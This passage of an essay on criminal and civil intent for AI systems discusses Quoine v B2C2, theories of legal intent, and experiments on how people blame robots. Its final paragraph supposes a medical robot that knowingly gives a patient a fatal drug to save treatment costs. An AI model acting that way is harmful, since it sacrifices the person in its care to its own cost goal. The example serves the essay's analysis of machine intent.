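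They add that the system wouldn't need moral feelings. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible if they know the law and can respond to the threat of punishment, even though they don't see why anyone should care about their victims. The comparison is useful, but a psychopath minds going to prison, while a program "minds" a fine only in the sense that its engineers have given fines a negative value, which they could delete. So the disagreement with Fenyk is about what a will is, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory can't settle it unless we already agree that a program's mechanism is its own.

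### The programmer's knowledge

Courts have so far had little need to decide what a machine knows. The best-known case is a civil one, *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. After a technical fault at the exchange in 2017, the program sold at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it.

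No one at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening. The court observed that the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and so looked to the knowledge of the man who wrote it. He had included the extreme prices as a fallback and did not expect other traders to accept them by mistake. The court ruled against Quoine. Lord Mance dissented. He thought the law must adapt to such programs, and that a reasonable trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

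The majority treated the program much as Searle treats a computer, as a thing with only derived intentionality. That suits the original pensions program, whose author knew what it would do with a triangle, better than it suits a system that has learned from examples, whose makers may not know what it will do. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, shows that this unpredictability can be a problem even when the user is plainly malicious. A commander who sends out a learning weapon in the hope that it will commit a war crime has the will, but if he can't predict its behaviour, he doesn't have enough of the knowledge, and prosecutors will struggle to prove he was aware that the crime would occur.

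### Intent for a purpose

Courts may be able to find intent without looking for a mind. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for deciding which promises bind, whom to blame and who should bear a risk, and was never a report on what goes on in people's heads. In the 1954 Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law can treat what an AI system does as intentional for a particular purpose, and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

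They are surely right about contracts, where the point is to protect people who rely on what others say, but criminal law is different. A jury infers intent from what the defendant did, but that doesn't mean it makes the intent up, any more than a doctor makes up a disease she infers from its symptoms. German courts have to determine separately, from the facts, what the defendant knew and what he accepted. De Jong seems closer to the truth in holding that criminal intent is the everyday notion of intention adapted to the law's purposes, and that it mustn't differ too much from that everyday notion.

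The adaptation can still be extensive. If someone foresees that his act may kill and accepts this, a South African court can convict him of murder, but a French court can't. His state of mind is the same in both countries. The two legal systems differ about what it deserves, and this gives us no reason to think that either has a better theory of intention.

Ordinary people seem to apply the words for guilty states of mind to machines quite freely. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), told 347 participants about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system, the more willing participants were to say it knew of the risk. They blamed the system more if they thought it knew, and they tended to shift blame from its human user to it.

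In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), the same two researchers gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. People attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three. They could have said that the robot "knew" only in a manner of speaking, but mostly didn't. This counts against Searle's claim that everyone understands such talk as a metaphor, though people can mean something literally and be wrong.

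Unexpectedly, people blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants held back to avoid excusing the responsible humans. If so, even these untrained participants were partly deciding what purpose blame should serve.

Lagioia and Sartor have a practical reason for asking what a machine intended. They compare two medical robots whose patients die of an allergic reaction to a drug. The first robot didn't know about the allergy. The second knew, and gave the drug to save the cost of further treatment. Better information would help the first robot but make the second more dangerous, so an engineer has to know which kind she is dealing with, whether or not she thinks a robot can have a will.
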